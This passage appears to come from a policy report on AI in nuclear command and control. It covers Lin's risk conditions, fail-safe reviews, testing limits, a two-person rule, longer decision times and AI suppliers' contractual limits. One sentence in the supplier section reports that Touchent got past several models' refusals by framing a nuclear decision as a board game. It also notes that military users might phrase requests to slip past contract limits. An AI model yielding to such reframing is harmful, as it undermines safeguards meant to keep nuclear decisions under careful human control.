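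Because Lin expects little from treaties, four of the five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concern what a country can do on its own. People should keep meaningful control, and governments should judge AI together with the weapons and plans it would support. A country should limit its own riskier uses of AI and look for uses that strengthen human control. The remaining principle is Lin's warning about verification.

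Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky, to help officials decide which uses to allow. The table shows how they apply to three examples.

| Condition | Predicting when a part will fail | Combining early-warning data | Recommending a nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the result | Yes | A few minutes at most | Only outside a surprise attack |
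| There is a known truth to compare it with | Yes | For ordinary launches, but not for a nuclear attack | No |
| Work can continue without the AI | Yes | Only if separate displays and trained analysts remain | Yes, if planners keep their skills |
| Someone can limit the damage of a failure | Yes | Only before a leader acts on it | Not after a launch |

Lin warns against adding up the answers, because the conditions measure different things. A strike recommendation whose result nobody could undo would still be dangerous even if it met the other five conditions. But the more conditions a use meets, the easier it is to defend. The list is more useful to an official than the phrase "human in the loop", because each condition leads to a question that an engineer or commander can try to answer.

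It also shows how design can change the risk. A warning program that replaced the sensor displays would fail the fifth condition, but it could pass if it ran on an extra screen instead. Officials could therefore approve or reject a particular installation rather than argue about AI in general. The weakness is that the government would judge its own projects, and a military that wanted a program could describe it more favorably than it deserved.

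Lin's example of AI that strengthens human control is its possible use in the US programme that decides who may work with nuclear weapons. The programme continuously monitors staff for signs of unreliability, such as criminal conduct, financial trouble or misuse of computers. AI could sort through this information and flag cases for a person to review. It could also help identify people at the door, for example by the way they walk.

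These uses meet more of Lin's conditions than a strike recommendation does, because a reviewer usually has time to correct a mistake. They could still do harm. If the software treated unusual behaviour as suspicious, it might flag an officer who often questioned alerts, and warning centres need such officers. Reviewers would have to know why the software had flagged someone, and commanders would have to make sure honest doubts did not count against staff.

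### Reviews, tests and records

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and regular check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out reviews that cover AI. It warns that AI undermines assumptions that older reviews may have relied on, for example that systems behave as designed, human judgement remains central and engineers can test a technology adequately.

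A country can review its own systems without showing its secrets to a rival, which avoids much of the verification problem. Reviewers with security clearances could read the code, interview analysts and follow a report from its first draft to a commander's desk. They could also look outside nuclear command, where most of the relevant AI is. After the US false alarms of 1979 and 1980, auditors working for Congress examined the warning computers and publicly described their faults, so some independent scrutiny is possible even for very secret systems.

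If reviews took place every five years and developers updated a program every month, reviewers would see one version in 60. A better rule would require a new review, or at least new tests, before any update that gave the software a different job. Reviews would give foreign governments only limited reassurance, since they would have to trust a summary written by the country that owned the weapons. Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits to check that they follow good practice. In a speech in July, Kimball proposed a standing group of experts from different governments to receive these reports, which would at least let countries compare their definitions of human control.

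Shanahan says that no current simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis, and considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. A staff that ran one full crisis exercise a month for ten years would complete 120. If the system never failed in any of them, the rule used for testing warhead parts would give 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than about one crisis in 40, and only if nobody had changed the software during that time.

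Tests are therefore better at showing that a system is unsafe than at proving it safe. If a program reports a missile base that doesn't exist in its third exercise, testers can reject it without running the remaining 117. Governments could require a program to pass before they use it, but keep the human checks even if it does.

Records of where information came from would make tests and reviews more useful. The American promise of human involvement in "informing" the president means little if nobody knows which parts of a briefing came from software. If each assessment included a record of its sources, an auditor could choose 50 past briefings and count how many relied on AI, how many of those a person had checked against the original data, and how often the check had found a mistake. The audit would miss any unreported use of AI, but it would replace a general assurance about human control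 with figures that could be compared over time.

### A second person and more time

Some proposals would make nuclear decisions safer whether or not AI is involved. In *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), the laureates and experts who met in Chicago asked nuclear-armed states to adopt a "two-person rule", which would require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. Their reason was that humans are fallible, and they had just called for more human control because AI is fallible.

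The rule's effect depends on what "involved" means, and the laureates' wording allows a weak or a strong reading. An American president usually hears from a military commander before deciding, so the weak reading might change almost nothing. The strong reading would require a second official to agree, which would end the president's sole authority to order a launch.

The strong version would help stop a leader who was reckless or had misunderstood a warning. It would be less useful if both people made the same mistake. If both had read the same AI summary, the second person would add little protection. A good rule would give the second person separate advisers and access to the original sensor reports.

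It would also make retaliation less certain. Suppose that each official has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an attack, independently of the others. If a launch needs the president and one named official, the chance that it cannot go ahead rises from 5 per cent to

1 − 0.95² = 9.75 per cent

If any one of three officials could give the second approval, the figure would fall back to just over 5 per cent. But an attack on the capital could kill all three at once, so they would have to be in different places. A government could also require the second approval only for first use, when there is usually time to find someone.

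The Chicago declaration also asked for more time to judge whether information is reliable and whether using force is wise. A year later, laureates and experts meeting at the Vatican repeated this request in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). They wanted states to lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before an incoming attack can destroy them.

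In a surprise attack, leaders can gain time only by accepting that they may lose missiles in silos and relying on submarines or other surviving forces. Waiting would be very dangerous for a country without such forces. The United States and Russia could wait with less risk than a country with a few missiles at known sites.

More time to decide would reduce both the benefit of using AI and the danger from it. If a president planned to decide hours after a warning, saving a few seconds of analysis would matter very little, and people would have time to check the original data. Officials would not need to agree on what AI is or where it had entered the process. Other countries could also verify part of the change, because satellite images can show that a state has removed missiles from its silos, though not that its leader intends to wait. For a surprise attack, changing the forces may therefore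 protect human judgement better than banning particular software, and may be easier to check.

The Vatican declaration also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The word "reckless" is easy to agree on in a declaration because almost nobody will defend recklessness, but in a treaty it would let each government call its own projects careful. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted in Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), considers the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on whether governments turn its principles into rules.

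### Limits set by AI companies

Companies that supply AI to armed forces could set their own limits by contract, for example by allowing a language model to be used to summarise intelligence but not to choose nuclear targets. The Vatican declaration does not call for such contracts, but it does call for developers to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and to be legally responsible if the models do not follow them. Outsiders could then see whether a company had any rule on nuclear use.

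A supplier would have trouble enforcing its rule. Once a model runs on a secret military network, the supplier may not see what users ask it. Staff might also use the model in ways just outside the contract, for example by asking it to rank an enemy's bases by importance without mentioning nuclear weapons. Training a model to refuse is also unreliable, since Touchent got past several models' refusals by presenting the decision as a board game.

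A government that disliked one company's terms could turn to a competitor or run a model that anyone can download. If all the leading suppliers adopted the same limit, avoiding it would be harder, because the military might have to accept a weaker model. Competition for government contracts makes such an agreement hard to maintain, and a company's new managers could abandon it. Kimball says the heads of AI companies have a moral responsibility to help, but nobody can count on them to do so.

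Supplier limits could still slow a careless decision. If a contract required the military to ask before using a model for nuclear planning, the request would create a written record, and someone senior would have to approve it. This would be most useful where a routine software update might otherwise bring AI to nuclear staff without anyone treating it as a nuclear matter.
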